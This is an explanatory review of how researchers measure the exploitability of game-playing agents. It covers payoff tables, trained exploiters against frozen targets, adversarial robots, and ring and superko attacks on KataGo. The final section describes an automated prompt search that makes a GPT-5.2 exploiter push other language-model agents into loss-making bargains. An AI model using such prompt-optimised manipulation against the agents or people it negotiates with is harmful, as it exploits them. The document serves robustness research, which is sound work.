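| A | – | 70% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 95% | 65% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 95% | 65% | 30% |
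| X | 95% | 5% | 5% | – | 35% | 5% |

X is the only agent in the table that beats A reliably, but it is a poor player by most standards. It averages only 35%, and it has no weight in the table's equilibrium because it would lose heavily to an even mixture of A, B and C. Under Nash averaging, X scores about −0.98 and the other three still score zero, so A remains tied for first.

A's average falls from 50% to 35% when X joins the pool, but only because the pool is so small. In a pool of 100, replacing one even match-up with a terrible one would lower A's average by less than half a percentage point. Alpha-rank is more sensitive to X. Under the same assumptions as before, A's score drops from 0.33 to 0.2, while B scores 0.4, C 0.3 and X 0.1. But X still comes last, so anyone who used the ranking to decide which agents to discard would discard X first, even though it exposes A's weakness.

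A researcher can find each strategy's weaknesses by looking at the lowest cell in its row. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, X earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points a game against A. The value of this symmetric game is zero, so A's exploitability is at least 0.9. Before X was added, A's strongest opponent in the table was C, which earned 0.4 points a game against it. A was just as exploitable then, but the table showed only that its exploitability was at least 0.4.

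A ranking helps someone choose an agent to enter against a mixed field, where few opponents would choose X because B and C would beat it. The worst match-up matters when an opponent knows that it will face A and can prepare for it. Finding no weaknesses proves little, since the pool may lack an opponent like X, so researchers also train opponents specifically to beat the agent they are testing.

### Trying every strategy

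For very simple programs, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by including every possible opponent. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) does this for matching pennies, a game in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. One player does better if the actions match and the other if they differ. Wolfram treats strategies as small programs and ranks them by total payoff to see whether winning programs tend to be complicated or simple.

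A finite state machine is a program with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. In a simple version, each state specifies one of two actions, and the opponent's last action determines the next state. With a fixed starting state, there are 64 ways to fill in the rules for two states, 5,832 for three and more than a million for four, although many of these machines behave identically. A match between two such machines can also give their exact long-run result, without sampling error, if it is long enough. The pair has only finitely many combinations of states, so their play must eventually repeat.

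Even a complete table contains no unexploitable machine for matching pennies. For any machine, there is another of the same size that tracks its state exactly and always chooses the winning action. Every machine therefore loses every round to some opponent, whatever its average score. A player has to randomise to be unexploitable in this game, and these machines cannot.

Even a complete table of results can also fail to settle which strategy is best. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) tried every strategy of a certain kind that remembers up to three rounds and found none that was best in general. Even with fixed payoffs, whether cooperation was a good idea depended on whether the winner was chosen after the first stage, when every strategy was still present, or at the end of the tournament.

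Testing every strategy quickly becomes impossible as games get larger. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). For almost any game that people play, a payoff table can cover only a tiny sample of the possible strategies.

### Do cycles shrink as skill rises?

A small sample would be less worrying if strong agents rarely beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this is true of most games people enjoy. They picture such a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. In their account, the shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everybody, and wide in the middle because there are many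 ways to be mediocre.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide middle exists, where many strategies of intermediate skill beat one another in cycles. In Go, for example, the rules allow strategies that no sensible person would play, which begin by placing stones in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Each strategy reads its opponent's number, looks up a prearranged result, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The prearranged results can be chosen so that at least 2^1000 of these strategies form a cycle, with each one beating the next.

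The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments. For each game, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents, mostly by running standard search programs at different strengths and with different random seeds. They filled in a payoff table and found its equilibrium, then removed every agent with any weight in it and repeated the process with those left. Each group they removed formed one layer. In the real games they tested, the layers were largest at middling skill and shrank as skill rose further. In Colonel Blotto, a game theory example in which players divide troops between battlefields, the layers kept growing as skill increased.

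If the claim is right, it helps explain why training against a varied population works. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, small populations cycled between strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest ones. However, the researchers sampled mainly ordinary search programs, used a 3 × 3 board for Go, and acknowledge that their procedure does not sample strategies uniformly. Few of the sampled agents would resemble an opponent built to exploit one particular weakness.

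The layers also allow upsets like X's. In the four-agent example, the procedure puts A, B and C in the top layer and X alone in the one below. A higher layer is at least as good as a lower one when each side can choose its best mixture, but an individual member can still lose badly to an agent further down. Even in a game with a very narrow top, the strongest agents could therefore still lose to a weak specialist, as the amateur-level program that beat superhuman Go programs suggests.

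## How is an opponent trained to exploit one particular agent?

Researchers first freeze the agent they want to exploit, called the target, so that it stops learning. They then train an opponent, called the exploiter, which is rewarded only for its results against the target, so it doesn't need to play well against other agents.

### Treating the target as part of the environment

When both players are learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A frozen target always responds to the same situation with the same probabilities, so the exploiter can treat it like the roll of a die. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this by rewriting the rules of the game:

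T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), where a_v is drawn from π_v(s).

Here *s* is the current state, a_α is the exploiter's move, a_v is the target's move and π_v is the target's policy. T gives the probabilities of the next state in the original game, which depend on both moves. In the rewritten game, T_α, the target's move is another source of chance, and only the exploiter makes decisions.

The exploiter usually starts by playing at random and learns by the same cycle of matches and adjustments as in self-play, except that its opponent never changes. This makes training a single-player problem, and Timbers, Bard and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) that the best possible policy in that problem is a best response to the target. If the agents are language models, researchers can search over wordings of the exploiter's prompt instead of adjusting a network.

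Freezing the target is also realistic, because a real opponent would face a fixed policy too. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

An exploiter can find weaknesses that self-play missed because the exploiter starts from a random policy. A self-play opponent improves by small steps from a policy that already plays sensibly, so it may never reach a strange strategy that would win. Gleave and colleagues expect a randomly initialised exploiter to succeed even if no small change to the self-play opponent would improve that opponent's results.

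### Why any exploiter gives a lower bound

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the standard formula for exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game. In slightly simpler notation, it is

exploitability(σ) = max_τ u(τ, σ) − v,

where σ is the target's strategy, τ is any strategy the opponent could use, u(τ, σ) is the opponent's average winnings, and *v* is what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly.

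A trained exploiter is one particular τ, so its average winnings can't exceed the maximum over all strategies. Its winnings minus *v* are therefore a lower bound on the target's exploitability. For example, the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time has an exploitability of 0.25. A half-trained exploiter that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40% would earn an average of 0.15 points a round against this player, which gives a lower bound of 0.15. An exploiter that had wrongly learned to always play scissors would lose an average of 0.25 points a round. The resulting bound of −0.25 is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

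In a game with no draws where the players take each seat equally often, two perfect players would each win half their matches on average. An exploiter must therefore win more than half its matches, by more than the margin of error, to show that the agent has a weakness.

The argument depends on the game being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative setting such as driving. A careful driver can't prevent every collision with someone trying to cause one.

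### Exact best responses in small games

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best response without any training. It starts from the final decisions and works backwards, choosing the exploiter's most profitable move at each point. If the target holds hidden cards, the calculation weights each possible hand by how likely the target would be to act as it did with that hand.

In the worst case, finding the opponent that best exploits an agent means visiting every position in the game. Researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version, in which players can bet any number of their chips, has about 10^160 decision points.

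Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact best-response calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Because the best responses were exact, no agent could score well merely because its exploiter was poorly trained. Several families of algorithms designed for games with hidden information, including those based on fictitious play, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods.

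### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces a shortcut for no-limit hold'em called local best response. It looks only one move ahead and requires no training, but it requires the target's exact probabilities of folding, calling or raising with each possible hand.

The method first treats every private hand the target could hold as equally likely. Each time the target acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the target would take that action with that hand. For example, if the target always raises with two aces but raises only a tenth of the time with a seven and a two, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces against the weaker hand by ten.

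The method then compares its own options, assuming that nobody will bet again after its next move. Suppose the pot holds 150 chips, a call costs 50, and the exploiter has a 30% chance of winning. Calling is worth

0.30 × 150 − 0.70 × 50 = 10 chips,

compared with zero for folding. The exploiter could also raise by 100 on top of the 50. Suppose the target would fold 40% of the time, and the exploiter would beat the stronger hands that remain only 20% of the time. Raising is then worth

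0.40 × 150 + 0.60 × (0.20 × 250 − 0.80 × 150) = 18 chips,

so the exploiter raises. The assumption about later betting is crude, but the exploiter plays legal poker throughout and never sees the target's cards. Its average winnings are therefore a valid lower bound.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The right opponent could win more than 3.18 big blinds a hand from each of them (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). That is at least four times the 0.75 big blinds a hand that a player loses by always folding.

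This was not visible in the competition results, where less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three programs. They all used similar methods, solving a simplified version of poker that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Most of the exploiter's winnings came from bets that the simplified games almost always included, so the main fault was probably in how the programs grouped similar hands. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four programs in these tests, although it had lost to one of the others, Slumbot, in the competition.

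### Learned best responses and AlphaZero

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced local best response with a method that can be used in other games. A neural network learns how good each situation is for the exploiter, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. On the target's turns, the search draws moves from the target's policy.

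They first tried the method on seven small games with known answers, where it obtained between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value against rough approximations of an equilibrium. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won about 1.26 big blinds a hand. Local best response had won at most 0.76 from the original Slumbot when free to bet in every round, but around 4 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet. As far as results against the original and a reconstruction can be compared, the general method did better than untuned local best response and much worse than the tuned version.

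The researchers then turned to Go, using agents trained by the published AlphaZero recipe. At full strength, these agents ran 800 simulated continuations before each move. Exploiters trained directly against them at full strength won only about 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. The researchers next used a curriculum, in which the exploiter started against a target limited to one simulation a move and kept what it had learned as the limit rose in stages to 800.

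Timbers and colleagues report that the curriculum raised the result to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the published learning curves, give 90% against the target without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. They estimate that with 800 simulations the target plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues tested the simulated robots from OpenAI's self-play experiments. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained with the runner by self-play won 47% of matches. An exploiter trained against the runner, whose policy was kept fixed, won 86%. The exploiter lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

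The exploiter must have found particular positions that disrupted the runner, because the runner did not fail against just any unfamiliar opponent. When the researchers matched it with a blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp, each won less than 1% of the time.

Next they stopped the runner from seeing its opponent, by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The same exploiter then almost never won:

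| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Sight helped the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurt it against the exploiter. If the exploiter had been winning by physically obstructing the runner, blinding the runner should not have helped. The test is therefore much stronger evidence than the win rate that the exploiter won through what the runner saw.

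The method was less successful in sumo, where a wrestler loses by falling over. The exploiter learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one target fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. Exploiters also did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the robots having fewer joint positions, which gave an exploiter less influence over what the target observed.

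Training the runner further against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then froze the improved runner and trained a new exploiter, which learned to lie down and trip the runner and won at least as often as the first. One round of further training had removed one weakness but left another, which is one reason to train against a population of exploiters.

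### Telling an exploit from better play

An exploiter with a high win rate may have found a flaw peculiar to the target, or it may simply be the better player. The formula for exploitability doesn't distinguish these cases, but a developer needs to. More of the same training may help an agent that loses to a stronger player, but it is less likely to fix a flaw that self-play never exposes.

Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the target, the target beats a third player, called the baseline, and the baseline beats the exploiter. For example, someone who always plays paper beats the player who favours rock, the rock player beats someone who always plays scissors, and the scissors player beats the paper player. In Go, amateurs can serve as the baseline for their exploiter. A grandmaster who beats a weak chess program doesn't complete such a cycle, because the players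 the program usually beats won't beat the grandmaster.

The blinded runner gives similar evidence. It is worse than the sighted runner against a normal blocker, yet it easily beats the exploiter that defeats the sighted runner. Gleave and colleagues conclude that results can be highly non-transitive even in games where players seem to have a clear ranking by skill.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a flaw, since an exploiter might play well in general and also take advantage of a specific mistake. For the AlphaZero replicas, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was a flaw, better play, or both.

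### Why compute and access matter

Anyone with enough computing power could beat a game-playing program by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply before each move. Wang and colleagues therefore report the computing time their exploiters use in training and in play. The robotics exploiters trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what their targets used, so longer training can't explain their success. Timbers and colleagues used roughly 128 specialised chips to generate games and four more for learning, far more than a casual opponent would have.

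The amount of training an exploiter needs also indicates how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared a strategy that always folds with a rough approximation of an equilibrium in Leduc poker, a very small poker game. The two strategies' exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter had more difficulty learning to beat the approximate equilibrium.

Researchers also need to state what access the exploiter had to its target. Gleave and colleagues used black-box access, meaning that the exploiter could play unlimited matches against the target but could not see its network. Wang and colleagues used gray-box access, meaning that the exploiter could run the target's network on any position but could not see its weights. Local best response needs the target's action probabilities for every hand the target might hold.

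The lower bound still holds when the opponent has extra access, because exploitability already assumes an opponent who knows the target's strategy. But the extra access does affect how worried a developer should be. An outsider can run an openly available agent millions of times, but may get only a few attempts against one offered through a service that limits use. Timbers and colleagues suggest giving more weight to ordinary results when opponents have little chance to probe an agent.

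### When the search finds nothing

Although a successful exploiter proves that a weakness exists, failure to exploit an agent may only show that the search was poor. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a poker program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Their exploiter, local best response, lost 0.54 big blinds a hand when restricted to the same bets, although an exact best response using those bets would have won 0.09. Against the same program, local best response won 2.4 big blinds a hand when allowed 56 betting options in the last two rounds.

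The first win rates against the AlphaZero replicas were 20% and 40%. Both are below half, so they don't establish a weakness if the exploiter plays both colours equally often. Timbers and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that one version was less exploitable. That inference assumes the search was equally effective against both versions, and the curriculum soon showed how much the search had missed.

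Strong targets make this problem worse. An exploiter that starts with a random policy loses almost every match, so if it is rewarded only for winning, it has very few successes to learn from. A curriculum helps by providing some early wins. Researchers can also repeat the search with different algorithms. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which tests policies for very large groups of agents, trains three exploiters by different methods and reports the best result, which it still describes as a lower bound.

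Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used some of these precautions when they tested Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker through self-play. In this game, each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how often a chosen digit appears across all the hands. The researchers froze Solly at successive stages of training and trained a separate exploiter for each seat. In the three-player version, each exploiter faced two copies of Solly.

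The exploiters averaged about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2, against a barely trained Solly, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly probably did become harder to exploit, since the high score against the early version shows that the exploiters could learn, and a network with layers four times as large did no better. It is less certain how much harder, because both sizes of network used the same learning algorithm, which may work well against a weak target but fail to find the subtler mistakes of a strong one. Solly still had a weakness in the two-player game, where it won 44% of 1,000 hands against its exploiter.

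## How did a weak player beat superhuman Go programs?

The search for an exploiter has succeeded most clearly in Go, against programs far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by occupying its last liberty. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

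In 2019, David Wu published KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. Wang and colleagues chose it as their target because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at each search step. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 steps per move.

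### How the exploiter learned

In ordinary self-play, KataGo learns from both sides of every game. Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also changed their player's search to predict the opponent's replies with KataGo's network, as in Timbers and colleagues' method. The faster version of this search predicts the reply KataGo would make without searching, so it is less accurate when KataGo does search. A more exact version repeats KataGo's whole search for every predicted reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of steps in that search. They obtained most of their results with the faster version, using 600 steps a move.

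The exploiter began with a random network and, like Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, played a target that became stronger in stages. KataGo's old versions are all public, so the exploiter started against an early one and moved on to a later one whenever it was winning more than half its games. For the second of their two exploiters, the researchers then gave the latest version more and more search, up to 131,072 steps a move. The exploiter could learn even from games it lost, because its network also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end.

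### Winning by inducing a pass

The first exploiter, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo.

This exploiter secures one corner and scatters a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes, the exploiter passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules of these matches, an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones border it. The scattered stones therefore cancel much of KataGo's territory, while the exploiter's corner counts in full.

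In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo lost because it misjudged when to stop under one scoring rule, a mistake that reveals little about the rest of its play. Go players could reasonably object that it deserved to win, since human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules they used, that its settings specified those rules, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

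A little search was enough to defeat this strategy. The exploiter's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 search steps per move, and it could not win when KataGo used 32 or more. More exact predictions of KataGo's replies raised the win rate at 8 steps to 88%, but it still fell to 8% at 16 steps.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no useful moves left outside its own secure territory. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. However, the patch created a new weakness, much as the revised Traveller rules did. Go has standoffs where the player who moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo could not. One exploiter learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

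### Capturing a ring

Another exploiter, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious flaw. It learned to make KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. Its training took about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the computing time used for KataGo. It played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but each game took a lot of computing time because KataGo was searching before every move.

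| KataGo's search steps per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The patch cannot explain these results, since the exploiter did just as well against the unpatched program. Because only 50 games were played, the true win rate at ten million steps could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still more than half. This much search is impractical for ordinary use because each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

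A Go expert on the team analysed a typical win by the exploiter. The exploiter opened so badly that KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the exploiter began building a small group that any experienced player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and let KataGo take the centre. KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that joined into a closed loop.

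From move 74, the exploiter took more than 100 moves to build a wall around the loop, trapping it between the wall and the supposedly dead stones inside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the loop and the game.

In most of the exploiter's wins, KataGo's network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. By then, it was usually too late to save the ring.

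Wang and colleagues checked whether the loop was responsible by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the loop. The change altered the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers also found a few signals deep inside the network that differed strongly between the two positions.

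Wu's explanation is that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again. The ring would seem to have far more liberties than it has, and so look safe. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the exploit, Wu says he is over 70% confident in the general idea. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so a counting method that fails only on rings would almost always work. The paired positions support his view that the loop causes the error, but they do not show that it does so through double counting.

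Searching further ahead helps KataGo avoid some of these losses, but not all. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 search steps a move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 steps, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the exploiter learned to set deeper traps as it trained against a KataGo that searched more. In a sample of the exploiter's wins against ten million steps, KataGo's last winnable position came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the wins against 1,600 steps. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

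Neither exploiter is good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the first one overwhelmingly and won two games against the second by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The second played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice grade. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which put it at some disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, since their exploiters often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

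### Transfer to other programs and to people

The researchers also tested the second exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo, using the same amount of search, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

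A person did much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and learned to build and capture rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program then available on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search steps a move.

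Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, lists Sai, Golaxy, FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero among the vulnerable programs.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Pelrine's 14 wins were against another version of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues do not give his win rate against Leela Zero. With only 15 games, his true win rate could also be as low as about 68%. Even so, beating such a strong program after giving it nine stones shows that he did not depend on a precise sequence of moves.

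The exploiter probably transferred less well because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing a different program. It had already lost games to KataGo because of wrong predictions. In four of the ten losses that the expert examined, the exploiter could have captured the ring but let it escape. In some of these games, it had delayed the capture because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. Its predictions would have been wrong much more often against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

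Pelrine, by contrast, knew what he was trying to build and could change his plan when the program made an unexpected move. He is also a strong player, so he could hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The exploiter usually gave up most of the board and had little left if the capture failed. Letting the exploiter use Leela Zero's network for its predictions would help distinguish between these explanations. If it then won nearly as often as it does against KataGo, poor prediction would be the main cause.

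### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Starting in December 2022, Wu had KataGo play about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings. He had selected these positions by hand from the exploiter's games. He wanted to teach KataGo about rings without making it weaker at ordinary Go.

The change worked well against the original exploiter. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. With 1,600 search steps a move, KataGo won all 400 games.

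Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 processor-days against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 steps a move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 steps. The exploiter still won by capturing rings, set up slightly differently, so the networks' extra training had not removed the flaw.

Ring training meant that exploiting the flaw took more computation. Extrapolating roughly from their training curves, Wang and colleagues suggest that a win rate above 90% against the ring-trained network might take about 10,000 processor-days, compared with about 1,200 for a 94% win rate against the network without ring training.

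In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions. A new exploiter won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 steps a move. It won 27% at 65,536 steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded with an exploiter that made larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps.

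They also found a flaw unrelated to rings. Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The new exploiter steers the game to a point where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids the move, and some of the exploiter's dead stones come back to life. This "gift" strategy won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 steps a move. Training the exploiter took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

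In the discussion below a copy of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that KataGo's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the superko rule. His best guess is that the network had learned to ignore the rule, because it hardly ever matters in ordinary play and the same shape is often harmless. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring error.

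Wu also explains why learning about one kind of ring doesn't protect KataGo from others. Rings vary in size, in the shape and safety of the stones inside, and in how many liberties each of the surrounding groups has. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and each combination can require different moves. An exploiter can win with only one or two of them, and once it finds those it has little incentive to search for more. Training KataGo on the exploiter's games therefore covers only a small part of the problem.

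### Repeated attacks and a different network

If one round of training covers too few kinds of ring, more rounds might cover more of them. Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could resist the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the exploiter and the rest were ordinary self-play, so its training included far more attacks than Wu's training run did.

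With 16 or more search steps a move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the exploiters from all earlier rounds. However, the exploiter trained against the final version won 42% of games at 65,536 steps a move, using only 26% as much training compute as that version. The exploiters in every round captured rings. These varied in size, position and the stones inside, which made little difference to a human defender, but KataGo did not generalise well from one variation to the next.

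The researchers also trained a separate exploiter that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With less than 5% as much training, it won 81% of games against the final version at 512 steps a move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Repeated training had therefore helped, at least when the program searched deeply and the attacker had little training. The main limit was that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and suggest looking for ways to produce attacks with less computing.

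Their third defence was to use a different type of neural network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points at each layer. Information about a large ring therefore has to pass through many layers. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might be better at recognising that a group forms a ring.

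Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched the best human players at 32,768 steps a move, and it won two of its three games against professionals. A retrained exploiter beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. Even the original exploiter, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps.

A transformer can therefore misjudge rings too, which suggests that Wu's original explanation was at most part of the answer. The test does not rule out that the type of network contributes, because the transformer program was weaker than KataGo and had only 16 layers. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the flaw. They suspect that the cause is the self-play training all these programs share.

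A human expert also carried out several of the attacks against the defended programs. So even if a defence makes a program harder for another program to exploit, it may still lose to a person who understands the attack.

### Are current versions still vulnerable?

KataGo's training has continued since the 2024 tests. Volunteers had contributed almost 93 million training games by April 2026, according to the project's training site. In September 2026, the project reported that it was training transformer models and that the training appeared to be going well.

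No one seems to have published a test of these newer models against a freshly trained exploiter, so it is unclear whether they still have the flaw. The earlier transformer program still lost, so changing the network may not have fixed it. Tseng and colleagues also cite a study in which a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but was still vulnerable.

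KataGo's training now includes many ring positions, which gives the new models an advantage that the experimental transformer lacked. Their ratings don't measure how much this has helped, because KataGo calculates them only from games between its own networks. Few of those games are likely to contain a ring, and none of the networks has trained to make one. According to the training site, relying on these games is also a reason the ratings may be slightly too high.

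## What do bargaining, market and war games reveal about language-model agents?

Researchers have had language models bargain, bid for contracts and lead imaginary nuclear powers against one another. Unlike an opponent in Go, a language model's opponent can talk to it, and may bluff, threaten or invent rules. The results are also harder to interpret than those from Go, because a model's choices can depend on the experimenter's wording as well as the game's rules.

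### An opponent that learns only from profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for agents that could exploit six language models. (The first author is not the Wang of the Go research.) Each target had a short, fixed prompt that explained the game and instructed it to maximise its own payoff. The exploiter, always GPT-5.2, began with a similar prompt, which a search program then rewrote over five rounds. In each round, the program wrote three variants of every remaining prompt, played them against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. It received only the profits as feedback, with no suggested tactics.

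One of the four games is a bargaining game in which two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, which it pays only if they reach a deal. A deal leaves a total profit of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 units, or 20 each if they split it evenly. If they fail to agree, both get zero. If an exploiter earns more than 40 from a deal, the target has made a loss that it could have avoided by refusing.

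The researchers played 20 matches against each target with the exploiter's original prompt and 20 with the best prompt from the search:

| Target | Exploiter's average profit, original prompt | Exploiter's average profit, best prompt | Target's average profit, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
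| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

The exploiter earned close to an even share from every target with the original prompt, but averaged more than 40 against five of them with the best prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted an average of 5 units in deals where it gave up 30.

GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.10 per match, even though its exploiter averaged slightly less than 40, the total value of a deal. The two averages add up to 26, which is what would happen if 7 of the 20 matches ended without a deal. In the other 13, the exploiter would have earned about 60 and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably better than most of the other targets at walking away, but it did very badly when it made a deal.

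The paper describes its confidence intervals as intervals for the exploiter's gains, but they are centred on the exploiter's average profit after the search. The interval for GPT-5.2 is wide, from about 25 to 53, which is also consistent with a mixture of failed negotiations and very profitable deals.

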